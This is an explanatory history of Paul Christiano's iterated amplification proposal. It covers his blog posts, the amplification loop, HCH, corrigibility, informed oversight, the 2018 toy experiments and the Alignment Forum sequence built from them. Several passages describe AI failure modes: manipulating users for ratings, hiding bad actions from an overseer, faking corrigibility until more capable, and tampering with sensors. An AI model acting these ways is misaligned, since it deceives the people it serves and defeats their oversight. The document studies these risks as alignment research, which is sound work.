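# How Iterated Amplification Was Compiled and Explained Beyond Paul Christiano's Blog

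## What iterated amplification is, and the blog where it began

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that no person can do or check unaided, while keeping those systems helpful to the people who run them. Many people call it IDA, for "iterated distillation and amplification", a name from a summary by Ajeya Cotra. Its originator, Paul Christiano, finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and was at the Alignment Research Center when Daniel Filan (2021) interviewed him. He developed the idea in public over several years, mostly in posts on his own blog. Most readers have since met it elsewhere, in an ordered sequence of those posts or in other people's retellings.

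### Work that nobody can judge

Training a machine learning system requires a way to score what it does. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where the score can come from. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can label a picture or judge whether a car drove well. But for tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, a single person can neither demonstrate the right behaviour nor take in enough of the situation to judge somebody else's. They called such tasks "beyond human scale". Waiting for the outcome provides feedback, but slowly. A city training an AI on the long-term record of transit systems would get each new data point about ten years late.

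In practice, developers use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of using user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that strongly optimises satisfaction ratings may learn to maintain fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly. The gap between proxy and goal matters more as the system gets better at optimising, so they treated the missing training signal as a safety problem as well as a practical one.

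### The loop

Iterated amplification keeps a person as the judge and gives that person help. Call the person H and the model X.

1. H answers questions alone, and X learns to give the same answers. At this stage X is an ordinary imitation of a person and can handle only simple questions.
2. H takes a harder question, splits it into subquestions, hands each one to a copy of X, reads what comes back and composes an answer. H and the copies together form a slow system that is more capable than X; call it Amplify(X). This step is amplification.
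3. A new model learns from the questions and the final answers that Amplify(X) gave. It learns to produce such an answer in one go, without H and without the splitting. This step is distillation.
4. H goes back to step 2 with copies of the new model as assistants.

Christiano and colleagues' implementation runs this whole process continuously instead of in separate rounds. It also trains a second model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines subanswers, so that H doesn't have to take part in every training example.

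The scheme depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy of X. Christiano and colleagues thought this was a mild assumption. The teamwork can be very inefficient, because X can still learn from a group of ten copies that does only 10 per cent better than one copy. The copies can work one after another, so the scheme can also handle tasks that are hard to do in parallel. And nobody has to manage the rivalries and conflicting preferences found in human organisations.

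Their method closely resembles the training of AlphaZero, the game-playing program, in which a slow search produces better moves and a fast network learns to imitate them. The rules of the game define success for AlphaZero, but in this method the only standard for a good answer is implicit in how H combines the pieces, and X has to learn H's values along with the skill. H also does less of the work over time. Issa Rice's stage-by-stage account on Issawiki, *My understanding of how IDA works*, follows the loop to a point where teams of assistants split and recombine even the top-level questions, and consult the human only for small checks on preferences, such as whether he really likes chocolate. Rice found that many explanations leave the human at the top, overseeing everything, and he could not see how such a system would keep up with AI that did not depend on a human overseer.

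Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one of them, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to say where a given item lands after dozens of shuffles. The algorithm only asked where the item lands after half as many shuffles, then asked the same question again from that position. The model learned to answer the long questions directly. Across the five problems, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 consultations of the algorithm, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, but the loop used about twice as much computation per question. So the loop can be stable even though the model's training target changes as the model improves. Christiano and colleagues said these experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up messy real problems.

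### HCH and the tree of 121

If every distillation produced a perfect copy, the models would approach an ideal that Christiano had defined in January 2016. In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it the best precise statement he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

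Another round of perfect training leaves a model X unchanged only if X = Amplify(X), meaning that X already answers every question the way H would with copies of X to ask. Replacing X with "the machine" gives the definition of HCH.

If the process stops after a few rounds, the questions form a finite tree. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues worked through the choice between two designs for a city's transit system. H asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness divides into whose needs each design serves badly, how many people will ride, and how well the service will run. That last question divides into breakdowns and delays, speeds and waiting times, and the cost of the last mile. Suppose each person asks three questions, except those four levels below H, who answer without help. The tree then contains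 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 consultations, including H's own.

Let N(n) be the number of consultations that the model stands in for after n rounds. The first model learned from H alone, so N(0) = 1. In each later round, H consults three copies of the latest model, so N(n) = 1 + 3 × N(n − 1), which gives 4, 13, 40 and, after the fourth round, 121. Each training example in these rounds needs one person and three model calls, so nobody has to assemble 121 people. Ten rounds would reach 88,573 with no more of either per example. Christiano and colleagues likewise performed only one step of decomposition in each iteration, and they described the end product, if all goes well, as an approximation to an exponentially large team of copies of H.

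The arithmetic assumes perfect copying, but real copying loses some accuracy each time. In the shuffling experiment, the amplified system answered questions at one depth slightly less accurately than the model answered questions one level shallower, because a right answer depends on several right subanswers. If each of the 121 consultations had an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and any error spoiled the result, the top answer would be right only about 30 per cent of the time.

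The finished model also does not contain the tree, which training discards. It may reach its answers in an entirely different way, including through shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues counted this as a strength, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient. But the good sense of the people in the imagined tree therefore guarantees nothing about how the model works inside.

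### What the system should be trying to do

In April 2018 Christiano defined the property he wanted AI to have, saying that an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. By the time of the interview with Filan he was calling this intent alignment. The definition covers motive but not competence. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned but mistaken if the operator prefers oranges. Christiano kept the definition narrow because he thought the problem of motive was more urgent than the other problems and likely to need different techniques. He acknowledged that an AI aligned in this sense can still make serious moral errors.

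Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, states that the aim is to build AI assistants that only try to help their operators and are competitive with whatever developers could build without that restriction. They need to be competitive because an aligned AI can't protect anyone if nobody uses it.

Christiano's approach to creating such a motive relies on approval. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, an early post from his blog, he imagined an AI that takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly. The overseer is whoever supplies the training signal, at first a person and later a person with AI assistants. This works best with a very smart overseer, and the post suggests a way to get one. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee a smarter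 one still. This process already outlines the loop in iterated amplification. Approval-direction can also be separated from iterated amplification, however. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, from March 2026, tries to rescue approval-direction from what it calls its IDA baggage and applies it to a different kind of AI.

Christiano hoped that approval would also produce corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, from June 2017, he used the word in what he called the broadest possible sense, for a disposition to help the operator notice and correct the AI's mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and remain in effective control. Other writers had mostly discussed corrigibility more narrowly, for example as whether an AI lets people press its off switch. An agent that acts on its overseer's present preferences needs no special mechanism for this, because it switches off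 when the overseer presses the button if that is what the overseer prefers.

He also argued that corrigibility tends to repair itself. An agent that slightly misunderstands what its operator wants still knows that the operator would like it to understand better, and it will build its successors accordingly. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. This self-repair matters for the loop because values may drift a little in each round, and a corrigible system will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift has destroyed its corrigibility.

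Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work had introduced the concept of corrigibility to AI, doubted that anyone should rely on it. As Christiano reported the objection, an AI might look corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in unforeseen ways once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano answered that the principle would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a proposition it could reconsider. They disagreed about how training embeds a disposition in a model, and neither had an experiment to settle the question.

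Training a model on an overseer's approval rewards it for making bad actions look good if the overseer knows too little to notice. Informed oversight is the overseer's ability to know what the model is doing and why, well enough that the model cannot hide anything relevant. Amplification ought to help the overseer do this, since H with several copies of X should be more capable than the single model they are training. Christiano granted in *Corrigibility* that learned corrigibility, like anything else a model learns, can fail on inputs unlike those in its training. To address this, he looked to adversarial training, which deliberately searches for inputs that make a model misbehave.

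### A place for thinking aloud

Christiano published most of this on Medium, on a blog he first named "AI control" after Nick Bostrom's phrase "the control problem". His index of the blog on the reference site Arbital, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists 41 posts, describes them as speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems, and credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The Alignment Forum's copy of that page was last edited on 2 February 2016, under his username paulfchristiano, so the 41 posts predate most of what people now associate with the agenda. In 2017, after an email thread with about a dozen people in the field, he switched from "control" to "alignment", and the blog became AI Alignment.

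The scheme also changed names, first from bootstrapping to ALBA, which Christiano specified in enough detail to write code for. His notes to the code, in *alba*, describe a theoretical system with "a number of deal-breaking problems". A later post presented ALBA as just one implementation of a more general strategy. Christiano said that this post overlapped extensively with the one on ALBA, but he hoped it would be much clearer. *Capability amplification* named and described the step in which H works with copies of the model, and "meta-execution" was one way of doing it. Issawiki's *Iterated amplification* lists 28 entries for terms that Christiano frequently used, several of them with variants.

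The scheme itself changed as well as its names. Early on, a reader could reasonably picture the starting agent as a person with a day to think about each question. In March 2016 Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the agenda, put roughly that picture to Christiano, who did not object. In October 2016 Christiano introduced security amplification, which restricts each overseer to small and simple inputs so that no single input can corrupt the person reading it. Under this restriction, the agents at the bottom of the tree lack much of a person's common sense, so intuitions based on the earlier picture no longer apply. Dai later wished for a post telling readers in big letters to discard those intuitions.

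The posts also depended on one another, and later ones revised earlier ones without notice. *Corrigibility* uses "benign", "act-based" and "approval-directed" as terms the reader should already know. Near the end, Christiano says he should have argued for corrigibility in earlier posts where he had argued for preserving "benignity", a correction that someone who found only those earlier posts would have missed.

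Other clarifications appeared only in comments. In spring 2018 Dai argued on LessWrong that an AI could probably not learn corrigibility safely through amplification. A translator uses knowledge she cannot spell out, and loses it if she has to work through a sentence in small pieces. Dai expected the same to happen to a person's sense of what being helpful involves. In the comments, he and Christiano found that they meant different things by corrigibility. Dai thought it required something near a human ability to understand the user. Christiano said he had meant helping to the best of the AI's abilities, however limited. If an AI hacks a bank because it misjudges its user's morals, it is incompetent, but that mistake does not make it incorrigible. He called his post unclear. Dai offered to publish a correction and asked what it should say, and Christiano replied that he had no simple definition.

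In this thread, Dai told Christiano that, among the people he had argued with at length online, Christiano's writings on alignment tended to be "the hardest to understand and easiest to misunderstand". He added that Medium made things worse, because it hid comments until the reader clicked on them and did not show who was answering whom. Dai was a careful reader, and Zhu's FAQ recommends his comments on Christiano's blog as good prior discussion of the agenda. Other researchers also misunderstood amplification. One of the developers of recursive reward modelling, a related proposal from DeepMind, recalled that the group had at first thought amplification was something quite different.

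Yudkowsky ran into a similar problem. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which he drafted in March 2018, he complained of many free variables. When he raised an objection, Christiano's reply would answer part of it but seem to make another difficulty worse, so Yudkowsky could not see a single consistent setting in which the whole scheme worked. There may be no such setting, but even if there were, a critic working from posts written in different years, with different definitions, would have had much the same experience.

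Christiano told Dai that he was torn over how much of his early thinking to publish, since it changed often, and that he had settled on a medium amount. Ozzie Gooen defended that choice in *Three Kinds of Research Documents*. In Gooen's terms, an exploration document records an idea for the first time. It is written for the most interested readers, and sometimes only for the author, and may make little sense until later work supplies the context. An explanation document makes existing ideas accessible. Gooen considered many of Christiano's posts exploration documents. They were numerous and novel, but they confused him and several people he had talked to. He had stopped seeing this as a weakness, because Christiano could have written only a fraction as much for the average LessWrong reader.

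Gooen said he had low confidence in his categories, and one commenter replied that a good document should explore and explain at once. The distinction still fits the posts fairly well. If they were exploratory, their lack of explanation is excusable, but someone has to explain the ideas later. In 2018 people were already judging the agenda, and for much of it they had only exploratory writing to go on. Dai himself told Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, that he often found Christiano's ideas easier to understand when someone else explained them.

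### Nine parts of the agenda

Christiano's posts supply no standard list of what the agenda contains. Anyone comparing a retelling with the original needs one, and these nine parts cover the ground:

1. **Intent alignment as the goal.** The AI should be trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds.
2. **Competitiveness with unaligned AI.** Aligned systems have to perform about as well as the unaligned ones that developers could otherwise build, or people will use the unaligned ones.
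3. **Training on approval.** The model learns to act as an overseer would approve, instead of pursuing a long-term objective of its own.
4. **The loop.** A person with copies of the current model trains the next model, over and over.
5. **Decomposition and HCH.** People must be able to split hard questions into easier ones, and HCH is the ideal that the splitting approximates.
6. **Corrigibility.** The AI keeps its operator informed, in control and able to correct it, which should stop small errors from growing over many rounds.
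7. **Informed oversight.** The overseer has to know what the model is doing and why, so that the model cannot win approval by hiding something.
8. **Protection against rare failures.** Some further method, such as adversarial training, has to prevent catastrophic behaviour on inputs that ordinary training seldom or never covers.
9. **What is unsolved.** Christiano thought capability amplification less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined, and the 2018 experiments left open whether people can decompose real tasks at all.

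## How the blog posts became an ordered sequence

On 29 October 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced on its blog that the AI Alignment Forum had left beta (MIRI, 2018). The developers of LessWrong had built the Forum to give alignment researchers a single place to talk and to help newcomers into the field. For the opening weeks, they arranged three sets of introductory posts. Two MIRI researchers wrote *Embedded Agency*, Rohin Shah compiled *Value Learning*, and Christiano compiled *Iterated Amplification*. Only 50 to 100 members could post on the Forum, but LessWrong carried copies of everything, and anyone could comment there.

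The Forum's first members wanted new research more than explanations of old work. The developers had asked the people they invited to the beta how often they would like to see various kinds of post, and 34 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, new theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine learning research 4.2, and clearer explanations of existing research 3.7. These people already worked in the field, but the sequences were also for people who did not.

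### The schedule

According to a draft of the sequence's index, a post would appear every two or three days, and at first Christiano kept to that. A preface came out in early November, and notes at the foot of the posts gave dates of 13, 15, 17, 20 and 22 November for the first five. The pace later dropped, with the notes giving 2 February 2019 for the second-last post and 8 February for the last. If those dates held, the 22 posts took 87 days, or about four days each. At the planned pace, they would have finished between Christmas and mid-January.

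The gaps between Christiano's posts were partly deliberate. In *Alignment Newsletter* 31, Shah told subscribers to expect one post a day from one of the three sequences. He said he would summarise them all every week, so people could read a short version of each Christiano post soon after it appeared. A *Value Learning* post came the day after the preface. When that sequence paused, unrelated material filled the days between Christiano's posts, first *Embedded Agency* and then a set of mathematical exercises.

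Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* became the second post in Shah's sequence, *Value Learning*. In it, Christiano argued that even if we knew exactly how a person would respond to every possible situation, we could not easily infer what the person wants. An AI that assumes the person always acts perfectly will copy the person's mistakes. To do better, it needs a model of which actions are mistakes, and no one knows how to get one. This is a good reason to prefer a scheme that does not begin by writing down or inferring a person's goals. A reader who followed only *Iterated Amplification* would have found little of this argument beyond a few lines in the 2018 paper on amplification.

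### What Christiano told readers to expect

Christiano wrote the preface for people who wanted a fairly detailed understanding of the scheme and were looking for "something more structured than ai-alignment.com". He thought a working knowledge of machine learning, statistics and online learning would help, but didn't require it. He hoped the sequence would give readers enough background to follow most public discussion of amplification, and that it would be useful even to those who never thought about amplification again.

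He also told them not to wait for a big reveal. After the first section, each post was supposed to stand on its own and take up a basic question that earlier posts had raised. Shah, by contrast, warned that many points in *Value Learning* would make no sense out of order. For *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano suggested that some readers might start with the third section, which describes the scheme, and go back if they got lost, while people who already understood the scheme could pick through the fourth and fifth. The index on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, numbers the sections from 0, so the third appears there as number 2.

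The preface gives the shortest version of the safety argument, which is an induction. It starts from a human, who is assumed to be aligned. If a team of the best agents trained so far is a suitable overseer for training a slightly smarter agent, and that new agent is also aligned, then the same step works again. Repeating it could produce very capable agents that are still aligned. Christiano presented this as a hope. He wrote that iterated amplification was at a preliminary stage and "best understood as a research program rather than a worked out solution", but he thought it was the most concrete framework anyone had for aligning powerful machine learning with human interests.

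### Twenty-two posts out of date order

The Forum's index groups the posts into five parts. It shows how long ago each post reached the Forum, which makes them all look the same age even though their actual ages vary by about four years.

| Place | Part | Post | First written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem statement | The Steering Problem | 2014 |
| 2 | | Clarifying "AI Alignment" | April 2018 |
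| 3 | | An unaligned benchmark | March 2018 |
| 4 | | Prosaic AI alignment | November 2016 |
| 5 | Basic intuition | Approval-directed agents | 2014 |
| 6 | | Approval-directed bootstrapping | by early 2016 |
| 7 | | Humans Consulting HCH | January 2016 |
| 8 | | Corrigibility | June 2017 |
| 9 | The scheme | Iterated Distillation and Amplification (Cotra) | March 2018 |
| 10 | | Benign model-free RL | 2017 |
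| 11 | | Factored Cognition (Stuhlmüller) | 2018 |
| 12 | | Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts | October 2018 |
| 13 | | AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification | 2017 |
| 14 | What needs doing | Directions and desiderata for AI alignment | 2017 |
| 15 | | The reward engineering problem | 2016 |
| 16 | | Capability amplification | 2016 |
| 17 | | Learning with catastrophes | 2016 |
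| 18 | Possible approaches | Thoughts on reward engineering | by October 2018 |
| 19 | | Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance | 2018 |
| 20 | | Reliability amplification | 2016 |
| 21 | | Security amplification | October 2016 |
| 22 | | Meta-execution | late 2016 |

The sequence opens with the problem statement, half of which dates from spring 2018, more than three years after Christiano began working on solutions. This order introduces newcomers to the problem before the solutions, which the blog never did. The last three posts all come from late 2016, so the sequence does not end with his latest thinking.

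*my recent posts*, a roundup Christiano wrote at about that time, lists both *Meta-execution* and *Prosaic AI alignment*, which was then called *Prosaic AI control*. He described meta-execution as his leading contender for amplification, although he found it totally unclear how well it could work. In the sequence, *Meta-execution* comes last, 18 places after *Prosaic AI alignment*.

The sequence also puts a correction before the older idea it corrects. *Corrigibility*, which contains Christiano's second thoughts about benignity, is eighth in the sequence, and an older post with "benign" in its title is tenth.

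### The problem, stated four times

*The Steering Problem* (2018) is a shortened version of a 2014 document. Christiano assumed there that researchers had already reproduced human-level abilities, such as predicting or answering questions, and that each one was available as a black box. He asked whether anyone could then write a program as useful as a well-motivated person with the same abilities. He called this person Hugh, who also appears in the definition of HCH. A program is as useful as Hugh for some purpose if people can efficiently convert any project that relies on Hugh into one that relies on the program. When a commenter asked why the definition mentions projects, Christiano replied that knowing some way of using the program exists isn't necessarily helpful if the person who needs it can't find it.

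Rafael Harth, who had read much of the sequence twice, could not see why it began with *The Steering Problem*. The other posts are about training a system from the ground up to have the right intentions, while this one starts from a finished system with human-level abilities. Ben Pace, one of the Forum's developers, answered that the post first made him feel he understood the motivation for Christiano's research. He said that *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* gives a definition but doesn't explain why the problem matters. Harth seems right that *The Steering Problem* fits badly with what follows. Christiano says in a note at the end of it that later posts supersede most of the original document.

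The abridgement was also rough, and still refers readers to sections 3 and 4, which Christiano had cut. Arbital's *The steering problem* preserves much of the missing text, including his answer to the objection that people could go on making the decisions, with AI systems as their assistants. He thought this would work only while the systems were fairly limited. He imagined a million people trying to oversee a billion or a trillion human-level machines, and a physics undergraduate in charge of a team of world-class physicists. In such cases, he argued, human oversight would become a bottleneck, and organisations that did without it would outcompete the rest. A newcomer to iterated amplification is likely to raise this objection, and the first post no longer answers it.

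*Prosaic AI alignment* still contains a related argument, that everyone might agree to use only handicapped systems that people can control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage. The essay mainly argues that researchers should begin with "prosaic" AI, meaning general intelligence built from roughly the techniques already known, without new ideas about how intelligence works. They could start on that case at once. In 2016 Christiano put the chance of such AI at more than 10 per cent, and the sequence reprinted the figure two years later.

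*An unaligned benchmark* describes one powerful system and how it could go wrong. The system searches through sequences of actions, predicts what it would observe after each one, and picks those that people would score highly. It might learn to make its sensors show good things while the world gets worse, because controlling what reaches a sensor is much easier than improving the world. Training might also produce a network that does well on every example so far but pursues a different goal, which becomes apparent only in an unfamiliar situation. Christiano used the system as the standard that a safe version has to compete with.

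*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* drew 73 of the 142 comments on the Forum, by the index's count, more than the other 21 posts combined. Shah liked its division of the problem into motivation and competence, because he thought most of the urgent danger lay in motivation. Wei Dai disagreed because Christiano's narrow definition put some problems that Dai considered urgent under competence, such as helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Dai also believed that MIRI had used "alignment" in a broader sense first. Christiano disputed the history, but he conceded that a definition was a bad way to imply which research mattered most, and he retracted the sentence that called the excluded problems much less urgent. That sentence is still in the post, though he said he should have updated the essay before it ran again.

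### From proposal to intuition

Christiano first proposed approval-direction as a standalone idea. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* starts from the expectation, common among researchers at the time, that most advanced machines would pursue goals. In an early roundup, *Recent AI safety work*, Christiano wrote that he had originally assumed the steering problem was unsolvable for any set of abilities. He now wanted to try solving it with approval-direction, starting with the easiest case, a system that answers questions in ordinary language.

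By 2018 approval-direction had moved into the background. The index lists both essays on it under "Basic intuition", together with HCH and *Corrigibility*. In a note there, Christiano says that these intuitions may be more important than the scheme itself, though they are considerably more informal. Yet in the preface he suggested that some readers might skip them and start at the third section, though he added that those readers should come back to them later.

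The part that describes the scheme is deliberately repetitive. According to the index, its first four posts all present variants of one idea, and readers should focus on whichever they find clearest and skim the others. Christiano placed Ajeya Cotra's summary before his own *Benign model-free RL*, which gives a general outline that can accommodate different methods of amplification, reward learning and robustness.

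Another contributor, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had founded the non-profit research organisation Ought. His post *Factored Cognition* introduces the question Ought studied, which is whether people can solve a hard problem if each of them works on a small part and sees only that part. Ought wanted to test this with human participants in place of the copies of the model. Such a test requires no model training, so researchers can find out whether decomposition works before machines are good enough to take part. The next post in the sequence does the opposite, training a model without using human participants.

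### The one experiment

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* describes the only machine learning experiment in the sequence. Christiano and colleagues gave a model, X, five kinds of puzzle, in which it receives a large collection of facts, such as the connections in a network, and answers questions about them. A hand-written algorithm stands in for the human, H. The algorithm never sees the whole collection. It can ask a few "primitive" questions, which get correct answers immediately, but must send every other question to X.

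| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Consultations of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after k shuffles? | Ask about half the shuffles, then about the other half from there; look up one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | Look up the definition, ask for the two values it uses, look up the result | 6,000 |
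| Union find | What label belongs to the group of vertices containing this one? | Ask for a vertex on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that vertex's label | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first open digit with 0 and then with 1, ask for both totals, add them | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one vertex to another? | Ask for the first vertex on the route, ask for the distance from there, add 1 | 24,000 |

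To find where an item is after 13 shuffles, H asks X where it is after 6, asks where that position leads after 6 more, and looks up the last shuffle. Once X can answer questions about 6 shuffles, H needs only those two questions and one lookup. If H had to split every question down to single shuffles, it would need 13 lookups, and splitting would save nothing.

The shortest path example shows that H does not need to know how to find the answer. H has no method for finding the first vertex on the route, so it asks X for a guess. It gets a rival candidate either by asking X again or by taking a random neighbour of the starting point. H checks that each candidate is adjacent to the starting point, asks X how far each one is from the destination, and keeps the nearer one. At the start of training, X answers at random, so its guesses and distances are useless. But some distances are easy, since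 H can check for itself whether two vertices are adjacent. Once X has learned those, it can help H choose better first steps, which lead to better distances.

The second model, which stands in for H, learned from records of H and X working on sample questions. It then answered far more questions with X's help, and X trained on those answers throughout. Puzzle sizes started at 8 and rose towards 64, increasing whenever X matched at least 85 per cent of its training answers.

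Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model learns from correct answers. Amplification learned all five puzzles with at most a modest slowdown. Near-parity was the result to hope for, because amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers to train on. It needed few consultations of H because splitting a question was much easier to learn than answering it. Union find and shortest path, the two puzzles with the most complicated splitting rules, also needed the most consultations.

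Besides replacing the human with an algorithm, the setup left out several difficulties. The puzzles had answer keys, which made success easy to measure, but the scheme is meant for tasks without them. X learned by copying answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues expected many important uses to require X to maximise a reward learned from the amplified system. X must practise on every subquestion H might ask as well as on the questions people care about. The designers could choose a range of puzzle questions that covered both, but for a real task they would have to construct one. Since H was a short program with no wishes, the experiment could not show whether a model trained this way would be trying to help anybody.

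Eight years later, it is still unclear whether people can split tasks this way. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), nobody yet knows which tasks can usefully be split, or how to preserve the purpose of oversight when they are. Subtasks can lose their context or reach the next worker without enough instructions.

### The open problems, and what stayed out

The fourth part of the sequence covers what the scheme leaves unspecified, and the fifth takes some of those problems further. *Thoughts on reward engineering* follows up on *The reward engineering problem*, and *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* follows up on *Learning with catastrophes*, which is about mistakes too serious to allow even once. The last three posts are about how to carry out amplification and keep it reliable and secure. One LessWrong reader noticed that the final two posts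 were missing from the overview, even though a note under the post before each one announced it as next. The Forum's index now lists both.

Christiano had planned a longer sequence. The draft index on LessWrong included two more posts, *Universality and security amplification* and *Approval-maximizing representations*, and ended with an appendix, Alex Zhu's FAQ in four parts. The final index includes none of these. The FAQ is probably the biggest loss. Zhu wrote in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* that it was meant to clear up common misunderstandings and was not an introduction, so readers who had just finished an introduction would have been well placed to use it.

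The FAQ also relies on posts that the sequence lacks, so a reader who moved from the sequence to the FAQ would still have had to go back to the blog. One of these posts is about informed oversight, and another describes strong HCH, a version in which the people in the tree can hold longer exchanges and refer one another to particular copies. A third covers universality, the question of whether repeated amplification can reach any ability or gets stuck somewhere. Shah later devoted a whole issue of his newsletter to universality. A fourth, *Two guarantees*, distinguishes doing well on average from never doing anything actively malicious. Issawiki lists informed oversight and strong HCH among the terms Christiano often used, so neither was obscure.

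Most of the existing criticism stayed out as well. The tag page for iterated amplification shows 54 comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* and 74 under Zhu's FAQ. Both debates took place a few months before the sequence began, and neither is part of it. The sequence also omits the thread in which Dai and Christiano discovered they meant different things by corrigibility. In 2018, Issa Rice compiled separate lists of Christiano's discussions with Dai and with Yudkowsky, which the EA Forum gives as further reading on Christiano. New comments did little to replace this criticism. Seven of the 22 posts have none on the Forum, including *Humans Consulting HCH* and *Benign model-free RL*.

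Judged on the nine parts of the agenda, the sequence is strong on the goal and the loop and weakest on oversight.

| Part of the agenda | Coverage | Where, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Full | *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* |
| Competitiveness | Full | *An unaligned benchmark* and *Prosaic AI alignment*; the 2014 argument about human decision-making is gone |
| Training on approval | Full | The first two posts under "Basic intuition" |
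| The loop | Full | Several descriptions and an experiment |
| Decomposition and HCH | Good | HCH, *Factored Cognition* and *Capability amplification*, but no strong HCH or universality |
| Corrigibility | Good | Christiano's essay, without Dai's objections |
| Informed oversight | Weak | No post of its own |
| Protection against rare failures | Good | *Learning with catastrophes* and *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*, but not *Two guarantees* |
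| What is unsolved | Good | The preface and the whole of "What needs doing", in Christiano's words only |

The gap on oversight affects the other parts. Under *Approval-directed agents*, one commenter tried to state the key idea, which is that the overseer only has to be slightly smarter than the agent because it can notice and correct mistakes as they happen. The commenter added in brackets that this assumes somebody has solved informed oversight, so that the agent has no information hidden from the overseer.

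## Ajeya Cotra's summary and the picture of a training loop

Christiano opened the central part of the sequence with *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had written for his blog. It appeared there on 4 March 2018. The post is short, has one worked example and uses little of Christiano's vocabulary. It is probably where most people first read about the scheme.

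### Safe training and powerful training

Cotra starts from a trade-off that developers face in training a learner, A, to be a good personal assistant. A could become far better at this than any human if someone could specify exactly what "good" means. One option is broad methods, such as rewarding A for how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences, or having it infer their deep long-term values from what they do. A can then discover strategies no human would have thought of. But since nobody can specify the goal exactly, A will optimise a proxy, and even an almost correct proxy may have a disastrous optimum.

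Narrow methods keep A close to what people already do. A can copy an expert, infer the expert's short-term aims, or earn a reward for each choice based on how reasonable a person finds it. This is much less risky, but it limits what A can achieve. Cotra asks how anyone could build an aligned AI far more capable than the best humans if we can only align agents that replicate human behaviour.

The 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues starts from tasks that nobody can judge. Cotra's starting point is easier to grasp because it needs no theory of oversight, but it suggests that safety comes from narrowness, which is hard to define. A commenter asked whether an AI rewarded for reasonable choices might engineer situations in which some choice looks especially reasonable, like a villain who creates a public threat to be seen defeating it. Someone replied that the reward for each step could be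 the change in how good a person judges the situation to be, V(s₁) − V(s₀). But over T steps those changes add up to V(s_T) − V(s₀), so a learner that maximises the total is just trying to reach a final state that looks good, which is the broad objective again. The defence was that the time horizon is short and that the person judges only actions they can understand. If so, the safety of narrow reinforcement learning depends on the overseer's understanding, which Cotra's post doesn't discuss.

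### From A[0] to A[1]

In Cotra's example, a person H uses a narrow method to train A[0], which then does an assistant's work as H would. A[0] is no cleverer than H, but it runs faster and H can use many copies at once. H gives one copy the job of scheduling a client's meetings, another the lunch order and another the household budget, then combines the results. Cotra writes this larger system as Amplify(H, A[0]). A[1] learns to reproduce its decisions quickly, H works with copies of A[1], and so on. In pseudocode:

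```
A ← random initialisation
repeat:
    A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

Two readers thought the first line was a mistake because random assistants would be no help. One of them then worked out that H can ignore the assistants and do the task alone, so the first pass trains A on H. Another reader wanted to add a line replacing H with the amplified system after each round. That would be wrong, because H is a human throughout, but the misreading is understandable. Cotra writes that Amplify(H, A[0]) "takes over the role of H as the overseer", which sounds as though the human leaves. Chi Nguyen later disagreed with Cotra about the human's role.

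A more serious problem is Cotra's assumption that A[0] reaches nearly human-level ability, which she acknowledges needs much stronger imitation learning than existed. According to a comment under the sequence's copy of the post, a discussion between Christiano and Vladimir Slepnev showed that this assumption was misleading, and Christiano said he would probably correct it. The commenter found it unchanged both on the blog and in the sequence. So newcomers kept picturing a capable office assistant at the bottom of the tree, though security amplification had already made that picture out of date.

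### The comparison with Go

Cotra explains the loop through AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its network, p, assigns a probability to each possible move. The amplification step is a tree search, which uses p to decide which lines of play to explore and finds better moves than p would choose unaided. The distillation step trains p to predict the search's choices directly, and the next search starts from the improved p. Progress stops when p can no longer learn how searching would change its probabilities.

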